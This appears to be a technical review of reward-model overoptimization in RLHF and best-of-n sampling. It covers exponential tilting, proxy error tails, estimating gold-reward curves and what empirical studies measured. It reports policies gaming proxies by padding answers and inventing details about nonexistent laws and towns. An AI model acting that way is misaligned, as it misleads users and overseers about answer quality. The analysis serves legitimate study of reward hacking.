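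Heavy-tailed errors make such a tilt waste KL divergence. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the proxy adds a 1,000-point bonus to a random one in a million outputs. By 6.2 nats, half the policy's outputs have the bonus and true reward has risen by 0.014. The rise reaches 0.1 at 13.8 nats. By then nearly every output has the bonus, so true reward increases much faster with further KL divergence, reaching 1 at 14.3 nats. In any experiment that stopped at 10 nats, optimization would seem to have failed completely.

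The threshold theorems become relevant to exponential tilting when many outputs share the maximum score. If every output above t receives that score, tilting approaches threshold selection at t as it gets stronger. But the errors are then no longer independent of true reward, because the cap limits them at different values for good and bad outputs.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked at the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They ran both models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also ran Starling on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the generated texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the distribution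 was heavy-tailed in the technical sense. The generated texts are the more relevant test because nobody uses random tokens as a base policy.

Sampling can't reach very rare outputs, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an adversarial method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise expected proxy reward by less than 0.03. Exploits that improbable aren't the kind Theorem 1 describes, which require little KL divergence.

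They concluded that the reward models appear to be light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. Samples of this size could also miss rare faults. Gui and colleagues show that mixing in a heavy-tailed component with any positive probability eventually brings m back to the base average. If the component affects one output in a million, 16,000 samples will most likely include none of the affected outputs.

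### Errors that depend on true reward

In the egg example, the proxy scores the correct answer accurately but overrates the useless answers by 0, 1 or 2 points, so its errors depend on true reward. We should expect this whenever the proxy and the true reward have the same maximum, because the proxy can then greatly overrate only poor outputs.

In a forum discussion titled *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, one participant argues that real errors won't be independent of true reward, so the outcome depends mostly on how good the outputs with extremely high errors are. Another replies that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". For the exact tilt, that is too pessimistic. Averaging first over the outputs with a given true reward, and then over true rewards, gives

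G(λ) = E0[V·M(λ|V)] / E0[M(λ|V)], where M(λ|v) = E0[exp(λU) | V = v].

M(λ|v) is the average factor by which the tilt multiplies the weight of outputs of quality v, before normalization. If the error X is independent of quality, M(λ|v) equals exp(λv) times a constant, which cancels in normalization. Otherwise, the errors shift relative weight toward quality levels where the average of exp(λX) is larger.

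When the errors at each level are normal with mean zero and variance σ²(v),

log M(λ|v) = λv + ½λ²σ²(v).

True reward's contribution grows in proportion to the tilting strength λ, while that of the error variance grows in proportion to λ². With strong enough tilting, any difference in variance, however small, therefore outweighs a difference in true reward.

Let true reward be 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let the error variance be 1.25 for bad outputs and 0.25 for good ones. The proxy is unbiased at both levels, and its correlation with true reward is 0.5. The log-odds of a good output under the tilted policy are

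λ + ½λ²·(0.25 − 1.25) = λ − λ²/2.

| Tilting strength λ | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.39 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 4.95 | 0.02 |

True reward peaks at λ = 1, returns to its starting value at λ = 2 and then falls almost to zero. This happens without heavy tails or bias. The regression has a single peak of 0.79 at a score of 1.25, then falls to zero because nearly all very high scores belong to bad outputs with large errors. If we swap the two variances, the log-odds become λ + λ²/2, and true reward rises faster than with a perfect proxy.

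Gui and colleagues call the corresponding result for the regression "scale beats shift". If the errors are normal and their variance is largest at one level of true reward, m approaches that level at extreme scores. The log-density of a score u at true reward v is −(u − v)²/(2σ²(v)) plus smaller terms. Its leading part, −u²/(2σ²(v)), depends on true reward only through the variance.

In simulations of best-of-n up to n = 512, with true reward uniform around zero and proxy errors that shrink as quality rises, true reward clearly began to fall as n increased in four of six settings. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of true reward, which left the selected outputs worse than random ones. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

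### Dependence that does no harm, and dependence that ruins

Dependence alone doesn't produce a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study true reward and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The regression is then a straight line with slope

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

and an exact tilt changes true reward by λ(a + c). Since a straight line has no turning point, true reward rises forever or falls from the start. It falls only if c < −a, which requires the errors to vary more than the true reward does.

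Some negative dependence between the error and true reward is even desirable, so independence is not the ideal for a reward model. At c = −b the slope is exactly 1, and outputs with a proxy score of u have an average true reward of u. Any proxy calibrated this way has errors that are negatively correlated with true reward. It tends to underrate the best outputs and overrate the worst, as cautious predictions do.

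Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that under threshold selection, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected outputs goes to zero while true reward keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. A weak correlation among highly selected outputs therefore doesn't indicate that true reward is about to fall. Under an exact tilt of jointly normal rewards, the correlation doesn't change.

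In the second example, true reward is exponential with a mean of 1, and worse outputs have larger errors on average. Over all outputs, the errors follow a power law. When the chance of an error above x is 1/x², outputs that score above 20 have an average true reward of about 0.0025. As the cutoff rises, this average falls toward the minimum true reward, whereas independent power-law errors would have returned it to the base average. A lighter error tail makes the decline faster here, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

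A developer can't rule out such outcomes by checking only the mean and variance of the proxy's errors at each quality level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that have mean zero and the same small variance at every level of true reward, but with a tail that gets heavier as true reward gets worse. This proxy would pass any test of bias or typical accuracy. But true reward has no lower limit in their example, and the selected outputs become infinitely bad as the threshold rises.

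Kwa and colleagues give a milder example in a footnote to show that Theorem 6 fails if independence is weakened to unbiasedness. True reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. They state that true reward approaches 0 under threshold selection, but the limit appears to be 1. Nearly all outputs above a high threshold have V between −1 and 1, but within that range the errors are independent of V and normal, so selection favors values of V near 1. The exact tilt approaches the same limit slowly, with true reward at 0.49 when λ = 2 and 0.77 when λ = 5. The example still supports their point, because true reward stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

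### Why overoptimization appears with light-tailed reward models

Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed and light-tailed independent errors shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and true reward. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features in the reward model that people dislike, but they say more research is needed on why high-error outputs are bad. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models of Gao and colleagues might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't.

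For an exact tilt with bounded rewards, the factorization supports a stronger conclusion than their argument does. Independent errors can't make true reward fall on any prompt, whatever their tails, so a fall proves the errors aren't independent. But Gao and colleagues used best-of-n as well as reinforcement learning, and under best-of-n, independent errors can also cause a decline if they aren't log-concave, as the 10-point bonus does. A roughly normal histogram of scores wouldn't rule out a bonus that only one output in 100,000 receives.

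## How can the curve be estimated from samples, and what has been measured?

Nobody can compute the exact tilt of a language model, but a developer who can sample from the base policy and score its outputs can estimate the gold curve G without training anything. The estimate works for weak and moderate tilting, but under strong tilting it depends on a handful of outputs and can miss rare faults altogether.

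### Reweighting a pool of outputs

Take one prompt and draw S outputs from the base policy. Score output i with the proxy, which gives U_i, and with the gold reward, which gives V_i. For a chosen tilting strength λ, the output gets the weight

w_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j),

where the sum runs over the pool. The estimates of true reward and KL divergence are then

G(λ) ≈ Σ w_i·V_i and KL ≈ Σ w_i·log(S·w_i).

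The same pool works for every λ, so one set of scores gives the whole curve. The last step is to repeat this for other prompts and average the results at the same λ. Fitting the regression curve m first is unnecessary because outputs with equal proxy scores get equal weights, so the sum already averages their true rewards.

As λ grows, the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs. For a pool of S outputs, the KL estimate equals log S minus the entropy of the weights. Entropy can't be negative, so the estimate never exceeds log S, which is 9.01 nats for a pool of 8,192. S·exp(−KL) is roughly the number of outputs that still have substantial weight. In this pool, it is about 1,100 at 2 nats, 150 at 4 nats, 20 at 6 nats and less than 3 at 8 nats.

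The estimate becomes inaccurate before it reaches the limit. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the exact tilt at 4.5 nats has an average score three standard deviations above the base policy's, and a pool of 8,192 outputs has about 11 above that level. At 8 nats, the average is four standard deviations above the base policy's, and more than three-quarters of such pools contain no output that high, so they can't reproduce even the average proxy score.

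Past this point the estimated curve levels off, even if the real one doesn't. At very large λ, each prompt contributes the true reward of its highest-scoring sample, so the average over prompts approaches the best-of-S value. A plateau at the right end of a reweighted curve may therefore come from the limited sample pool alone. Adding prompts smooths the plateau but doesn't remove it.

The weighted sum over the pool is an unbiased estimate of the expected true reward of a different method, soft best-of-n with n = S. This method draws n outputs and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(λU).

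### Using fewer gold labels

When true reward means human ratings, collecting them for 8,192 outputs per prompt is impractical. Since the gold curve depends on true reward only through m, one can rate a small sample, fit m to it, and replace each V_i in the weighted sum with its fitted value. A random sample of 300 outputs includes only about three from the top percentile, which matters most under strong tilting, so it makes sense to rate additional high-scoring outputs. Choosing outputs by their proxy score doesn't bias the estimate of m, because m is the average true reward at a given score.

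The choice of fitting method matters more. Isotonic regression, a natural choice for someone who trusts the proxy, fits the best curve that never decreases. Such a fit can't produce a gold curve that falls, so it rules out overoptimization regardless of the data. Bins and splines can fit a curve that decreases, so they don't rule it out.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, compare these methods with a formula that needs only two numbers. For small KL divergence, they extend the square-root law by one term:

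G − G(0) ≈ A·√KL + B·KL.

Here A is √2·ρ·sd(V), as before. Write Z for the proxy reward rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and V̄ for true reward minus its average. Then

B = E0[V̄Z²] − ⅔·E0[V̄Z]·E0[Z³].

The first part is positive when outputs far from the average proxy score, on either side, have above-average true reward. The second corrects for skewness in the proxy scores, which changes how much tilting corresponds to a nat of KL divergence.

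Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, estimating A and B from 30% of the items and predicting the curve on the other 70%. The formula had a lower error than the square-root term alone and did about as well as bins, splines and isotonic regression. They tested only up to 0.10 nats, where the mean of a normally distributed proxy score has shifted by less than half a standard deviation, and they make no forecast beyond that range.

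The three-score example justifies that restraint. True reward peaks at 1.27 nats, but B is 0.016, and a slightly positive B does not indicate a peak. At that peak, the formula predicts a gain of 0.39, while the actual gain is 0.23.

### One prompt at a time

The tilted policy has a separate normalizing factor for each prompt, because a user chooses the prompt and the model chooses only the answer. If we throw the outputs for all prompts together and fit one regression, the result can point the wrong way. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally likely outputs:

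| Prompt | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (hard) | 0 | 0.2 |
| A (hard) | 1 | 0 |
| B (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| B (easy) | 2 | 0.8 |

On each prompt, the higher-scoring answer has a true reward 0.2 lower. But when the prompts are pooled, the average true reward rises in a straight line, from 0.2 at a score of 0 to 0.5 at a score of 1 and 0.8 at a score of 2. The pooled correlation between score and true reward is 0.51.

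| Tilting strength λ | Average true reward, tilted per prompt | Prediction from the pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| ∞ | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The pooled calculation predicts a gain because it moves probability from prompt A to prompt B, which no policy can do. The pooled covariance of 0.15 is the sum of a within-prompt part, −0.05, and a between-prompt part, 0.20. Only the within-prompt part affects the slope of the gold curve.

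A reward model's scores may include an arbitrary offset that depends only on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding such an offset doesn't change any comparison between answers to the same prompt. Training on these comparisons therefore can't determine the offset. The offset doesn't affect the tilted policy, but it does affect a regression that pools data across prompts.

The difference can be large. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, which implies that they accounted for about seven-eighths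 of the overall covariance between scores and labels. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would achieve, partly because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, which led to ties. The candidates came from several models and system prompts, so the within-prompt correlation could be different under any single base policy.

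Replacing scores with within-prompt ranks removes the between-prompt part, which is enough for best-of-n. Tilting gives an output at rank r the weight exp(λq(r))/Z, where q(r) is the score at that rank on that prompt. These weights are the same across prompts at every λ only if the prompts have the same distribution of proxy scores, apart from a constant shift. For example, if scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, tilting at λ = 1 moves the average score to the 84th percentile on the first prompt and the 98th on the second. An average regression over ranks can't represent this difference, so it is safer to compute each prompt's curve separately and average the curves.

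Choi and colleagues applied the tilt to a pooled set of items, which they note may change the mix of prompts. Their tests therefore support the formula more strongly for a tilt over a fixed set of items than for a tilted policy.

### How the peak grows with training data

Aouad and colleagues applied per-prompt reweighting to 128 prompts, with 8,192 responses each. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they computed the average gold reward over a range of tilting strengths and recorded the maximum.

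They then asked which function of the number of comparisons, M, best describes how the maximum grows. Each candidate had a free intercept and slope. These are the shares of variance (R²) that four functions explain under tilting:

| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
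| 1.7B | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The √(log M) fits for best-of-n were all within 0.01 of those for tilting.

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They provide much weaker evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M, which are nearly straight-line functions of each other over this range of M. Statistical tests favored √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest.

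Despite its size, the experiment provides limited evidence about the curve's shape. Aouad and colleagues plot whole gold curves only for best-of-n, at four training sizes. For tilting they plot only the peaks, so the paper doesn't show how far true reward falls after the peak, or whether it falls in every case. They also compute KL divergences over the pool, where they can't exceed 9.01 nats.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

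HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, needs proxy and true scores for a set of outputs, which the developer collects once. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, so it tilts by rank instead of by raw score, and then solves Cov_λ(V, U) = 0. For best-of-n, with Q(r) the mean true reward at rank r, the corresponding condition is

∫ Q(r)·(1 + n·log r)·r^(n−1) dr = 0,

with n treated as continuous and rounded at the end.

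For soft best-of-n, the paper's main text and appendix give different conditions. The main text requires the covariance over all outputs of the method to be zero. The appendix requires the average covariance within each set of n draws to be zero, and its derivation is correct. When n = 1, there is only one draw to choose from, so λ has no effect and the derivative is always zero, but the overall covariance is that of the base policy, which usually isn't zero. The two conditions converge as n grows.

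Khalaf and colleagues first test HedgeTune on a case with an exact answer. The proxy score u is uniform between 0 and 1, and true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, with a single peak at the 92nd percentile. Expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). It rises from 0.19 for one draw to 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie exactly, then falls to 0.32 by n = 80. HedgeTune found the correct peak for best-of-n. For soft best-of-n, simple density estimates made the search numerically unstable.

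In the synthetic experiment, the proxy goes wrong only among its highest scores. The experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, generated by a small Pythia model, and took a reward model's score as the true reward. With the reversal confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. This compares the chance of beating a random summary by at least 10%, not average true reward.

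In the second experiment, the proxy's faults came from training. Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing feedback methods, and used an established reward model as the gold reward. They trained very small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of labels randomized, and used four random seeds for each setting. They tested best-of-n and its variants.

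The shape of the curve varied from run to run. Without label noise, true reward rose and then fell in some runs with 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. Label noise or a smaller training set made this pattern more pronounced. In other runs, true reward declined from the first extra draw, so the base policy was best. In some runs with label noise and 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, true reward fell or stayed flat up to moderate n and then suddenly rose.

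A best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than the rank regression does, so if the curve really falls and then rises, the rank regression averaged over prompts must also fall and then rise. The observed rise came at large n, where each prompt's estimate is based on few responses, so some of it may be noise. Khalaf and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

### Which reward models have a regression that turns down?

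Gui and colleagues examined the regression itself for 13 learned reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction following), giving 65 model-task pairs. They used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt and objective tests of correctness. For each pair, they compared the fraction of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the fraction among all 32.

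In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems:

| Reward model | Pairs of answers ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss in correctness from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
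| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus had a statistically supported rise and fall in true reward. For the four models with a best n of 1, selecting by score lowered true reward from the start. High-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have a docstring and explanatory prose around the code. These are correlations and don't prove what the reward models respond to.

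All six models were also close to or below chance at ranking pairs of programs, so ranking accuracy alone would have revealed the problem too. On held-out data, ranking accuracy predicted where a cap on n would help almost as well as the top-four comparison did. In theory, a proxy can have high ranking accuracy and still do badly among its highest-scoring samples, but this collection didn't contain a clear case.

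The fault also depended on the base policy. With Eurus, the top four programs were better than average by 0.130 when Llama-3-8B wrote them and worse by 0.127 when Claude 3 Haiku did. For the other five reward models, the difference from average also changed sign between base policies. This is expected because m is an average over the outputs of a particular base policy, so the regression curve depends on both the reward model and the base policy.

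A second experiment kept the answers fixed and changed only the proxy's input. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no curve fell significantly. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model saw only the answers, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 0.060 at n = 256. The top 1% of answers went from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format produced no significant fall, so the missing question isn't the whole explanation. The answer-only condition also put the answer in place of the user's message, and this change of format may have caused the drop.

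### What a pool can't reveal

The other 59 pairs show no fall up to n = 32, but they could still fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of K answers can rule out a fall beyond n = K. For any regression and any K, another regression has a best-of-n curve that stays arbitrarily close to the first up to n = K and later returns to the average true reward of a random answer. The two regressions differ only in a top fraction of ranks so small that K draws almost never reach it.

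Best-of-n is safe from such rare faults while n stays well below K. Tilting has no such safe range, because it depends on the size of a score as well as its rank. Suppose proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, but one output in a million gets 10 extra points. At λ = 1.38, half of the tilted policy's outputs have the bonus, and the KL divergence is 7.2 nats. More than 99% of pools of 8,192 contain no such output. The KL divergence estimated from one of these pools would be about 1 nat, far from the 9-nat limit, and the effective number of outputs would look large enough. If the outputs with the bonus have no true reward, the estimated true reward is about twice the actual value. A somewhat larger pool would probably miss the fault too, but a search for high-scoring outputs might find it.

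### True reward against proxy reward

True reward can be plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. The slope of this plot shows directly how much true reward changes with each additional unit of proxy reward. Under an exact tilt, the slope is b(λ), the weighted average slope of m.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, report a closely related number. They put both rewards on a common scale and calculate the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward, which is one minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. It is zero when gold reward rises as much as the proxy, one when gold reward doesn't change, and above one when gold reward falls below its starting value. They applied it to best-of-n with 256 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, and to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

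In one reinforcement learning run, this share rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, while gold reward peaked around step 370 and then stayed flat. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy family, the share ended between 0.41 and 0.66. Gold reward never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. A plateau with that cause would be different from a plateau in m. If the penalty stopped the policy near the peak, a weaker penalty should let true reward fall. In an exploratory run with a fifth of the penalty, gold reward dropped by 0.067 standard deviations, but this is a small effect from a single setting.

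The two proxies in these runs each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but they led to opposite behavior. Policies optimized against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in at least 97% of test questions. With the Llama proxy, the rate was 17% for one policy family and 30% for the other, but these policies left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

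### Can the regression be recovered from the curve?

Published papers often show a gold curve without the underlying scores, so it would be useful to work backward from G to m. In principle this has a unique answer. Suppose we know G exactly over some interval of λ, along with the base distribution of proxy scores p0. We can then calculate Z(λ) and form

G(λ)·Z(λ) = Σ p0(u)·m(u)·exp(λu).

The right-hand side is the Laplace transform of the product p0·m, with the sign of λ reversed. Two different functions can't have the same transform over an interval of λ, so the transform and p0 together determine m at every score the base policy produces. We need to know p0 because skewed proxy scores can also bend the gold curve.

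In practice, small errors in G turn into large errors in m. The three-score example has only three unknowns, so three measurements suffice. Solving the equations for λ = 0, 1 and 2 gives

m(2) ≈ 9.1·G(0) − 15.2·G(1) + 7.1·G(2).

With exact values, the terms cancel and m(2) correctly comes out as 0. But if each measurement is off by 0.01, the answer can be off by 0.31. The problem is worse with continuous scores. If the scores are normal, undoing the blur for a ripple in m that repeats every two standard deviations multiplies any error at that scale by about 140. For a ripple that repeats every standard deviation, the factor is hundreds of millions.

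Assuming that m is smooth or has a single peak stabilizes the inversion, but any detail missing from the data then comes from the assumption. If the curve is averaged over prompts, the result is also ambiguous, because many different sets of per-prompt regressions produce the same average. With the scored samples, one can avoid these problems by averaging the true reward of outputs in each narrow band of proxy scores, separately for each prompt.

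## Do real training and sampling methods follow the tilted curve?

Reweighting a pool of samples shows what an exact tilt would do, but the policies that developers use come from a training run or a selection rule. For any policy π, however it came about, expected true reward splits into two parts:

E_π[V] = E_π[m(U)] + E_π[V − m(U)],

where m is still the regression curve of the base policy. The first part is what π would earn if its outputs at each proxy score were as good, on average, as the base policy's outputs at that score. The second part is the within-score drift, the amount by which they are better or worse. Drift is zero for an exact tilt, and for any other method that multiplies the probabilities of equal-scoring outputs by the same factor.

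### When training changes the mix

In an invented example, a base policy's outputs all have a proxy score of 0 or 1. Those that score 0 have an average true reward of 0.3. Of those that score 1, three-quarters are careful answers with a true reward of 1, and the rest are padded answers with a true reward of 0, so the average true reward, m, rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

| Policy | Share scoring 1 | Careful answers among these | E[m(U)] | Drift | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
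|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 2.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Trained, more padding | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Trained, more care | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.66 | +0.16 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The last three policies have the same distribution of proxy scores, so they look the same on any plot of proxy reward. Because m rises with the proxy score, no exact tilt can lower true reward here, but the policy that learned to pad its answers still has lower true reward than the base policy.

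Training can change the mix of answers at a given proxy score because a network doesn't store a separate probability for each output. A gradient step that makes one padded answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely. If padding is easier to learn than care, padded answers will become more common relative to careful ones with the same score.

KL divergence splits in a similar way, into the divergence between the two distributions of scores and the average divergence within each score. For the padding policy these are 0.83 and 0.36 nats. For an exact tilt, the within-score divergence is zero. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the drift to the square root of half the within-score divergence. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, which the drift couldn't exceed anyway.

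When β is small, a policy can nearly maximize the KL-penalized objective and still produce very different outputs from the tilt. Its shortfall on the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the tilt, by the identity that proved the tilt optimal. With β = 0.005, a shortfall of 0.01 units of proxy reward corresponds to a divergence of 2 nats. A policy would diverge that much if it dropped all of the tilt's outputs except one kind that makes up 14% of them.

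### Sampling methods

Best-of-n has no drift, because it selects outputs by proxy score alone. It gives an output at rank r the weight n·r^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n−1)·log r). So best-of-n is exactly an exponential tilt of strength n − 1, with log r as the proxy instead of the original score. It averages the same m as a tilt on the original score, but with different weights.

Best-of-n and the exact tilt can have very different true rewards at the same KL divergence. In the three-score example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 have base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the true reward is 1 for a score of 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-n is therefore 0.99ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ. This peaks at 0.71 for n = 25, where the KL divergence from the base distribution is 1.96 nats. The exact tilt with the same KL divergence has an expected true reward of 0.30. Its expected proxy reward is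 higher, 1.28 against 1.15, because 49% of its outputs score 2, compared with 22% for best-of-25.

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws with probability proportional to exp(λU), lies between the two. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a formula for its policy. It multiplies the base probability of an output y by

E[ n·exp(λU(y)) / (exp(λU(y)) + S) ],

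where S is the sum of exp(λU) over the other n − 1 draws. This factor depends on y only through its score, so again there is no drift. When n is large, S/n is close to the normalizer Z and the policy approaches the exact tilt. When n is fixed and λ grows, it approaches best-of-n.

Soft best-of-n can't multiply an output's probability by more than n, so the approximation fails when the tilt depends on very rare outputs. In the three-score example, 78% of pools of 25 contain no output with a score of 2, so soft best-of-25 returns one at most 22% of the time, however large λ is. The exact tilt at λ = 5 returns one 94% of the time. A developer who used soft best-of-n to predict the effect of strong tilting would therefore miss most of the decline in true reward. For someone who only wants good outputs, this limit is an advantage. Aminian and colleagues found that softening the choice reduces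 overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another approximation, Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one parameter, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. If proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, averaging the best-of-n densities over the random n gives

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

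Apart from the slowly varying factor μu + 1, this is an exponential tilt. Khalaf and colleagues report that Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher than the exact tilt with the same expected proxy reward. Evaluating their formulas gives a smaller maximum, about 0.0007 nats, for μ between 3 and 4. For ordinary best-of-n, the largest gap is 0.023 nats, at n = 3.

If a policy has the same expected proxy reward as the exact tilt, the gap between their KL divergences from the reference policy equals the policy's KL divergence from the tilt. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much their expected true rewards can differ. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.007 nats means that Best-of-Poisson and the tilt differ by at most 0.06 in expected true reward, whatever the shape of m.

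But all this assumes uniform scores. Khalaf and colleagues call Best-of-Poisson an approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is right only if training uses percentiles instead of the reward model's raw scores. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson ignores the size of a score. In the three-score example, its true reward peaks at 0.70, close to best-of-n's 0.71 and far above the maximum of 0.32 from tilting by the score.

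Both methods also need many more draws as the KL divergence grows. Best-of-Poisson needs μ + 1 draws on average for a KL divergence of about log(μ + 1) − 1 nats, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per answer. Reinforcement learning can go past 100 nats, which no sampling method can reach.

### Does the KL coefficient set the tilting strength?

A training run might produce an exact tilt whose strength isn't 1/β. To see how, imagine an ideal algorithm that, at each step, multiplies the probability of every output by

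exp(η·(U − β·log(π/π0)))

and renormalizes, where η is a step size. If the current policy is a tilt with strength θ, then log(π/π0) is θU minus a constant, so the next policy is a tilt with strength θ + η(1 − βθ). Starting from the base policy, the strength after t small steps is about

θ(t) = (1 − exp(−ηβt))/β.

Early in training, the tilt strength is about ηt, which doesn't depend on β. It comes near 1/β only after about 1/(ηβ) steps. A run that stops earlier has followed the tilted curve, but only to a strength below 1/β.

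Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one batch of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs but no measurably higher gold reward.

So the tilting strength isn't simply 1/β. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had β = 0, for which the formula λ = 1/β gives an infinite strength at every step, yet gold reward rose, peaked and fell during training. In the ideal algorithm with β = 0, the strength grows in proportion to t, and KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to t², at least at first. Gao and colleagues saw KL divergence grow about quadratically, but any policy that moves steadily in one direction would show the same growth at small distances.

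Their result also implies that the runs weren't all exact tilts. At a common strength, only one tilt has a given KL divergence, and it has the highest proxy reward possible at that divergence. The penalized policies had more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, so they must have been closer to the tilt, yet their gold reward was no better. Perhaps m was flat over those scores, or perhaps the unpenalized runs made up the difference through drift. The experiment didn't measure m, so we can't tell which. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they note that PPO already implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy.

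Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the relation between β and strength more directly. They trained policies with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the average of the others for the same prompt. They then edited the reward model, for example to score headers higher, and tracked the policy's response. If training relaxes toward the exact tilt as in the formula above, the initial response should not depend on β and the final response should be proportional to 1/β. The initial response did not depend on β, but the response leveled off at about half of what 1/β implies.

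In one experiment, after a rise in the price of a feature, the data fitted a coefficient of β + β0, with β0 ≈ 0.0065. In a later test with the forecast fixed in advance, β0 was 0.0029. At the experiments' usual β of 0.005, these values correspond to tilting strengths of about 87 and 127 instead of 200. Something in the training process acts like an additional penalty, and its size varies too much to correct for.

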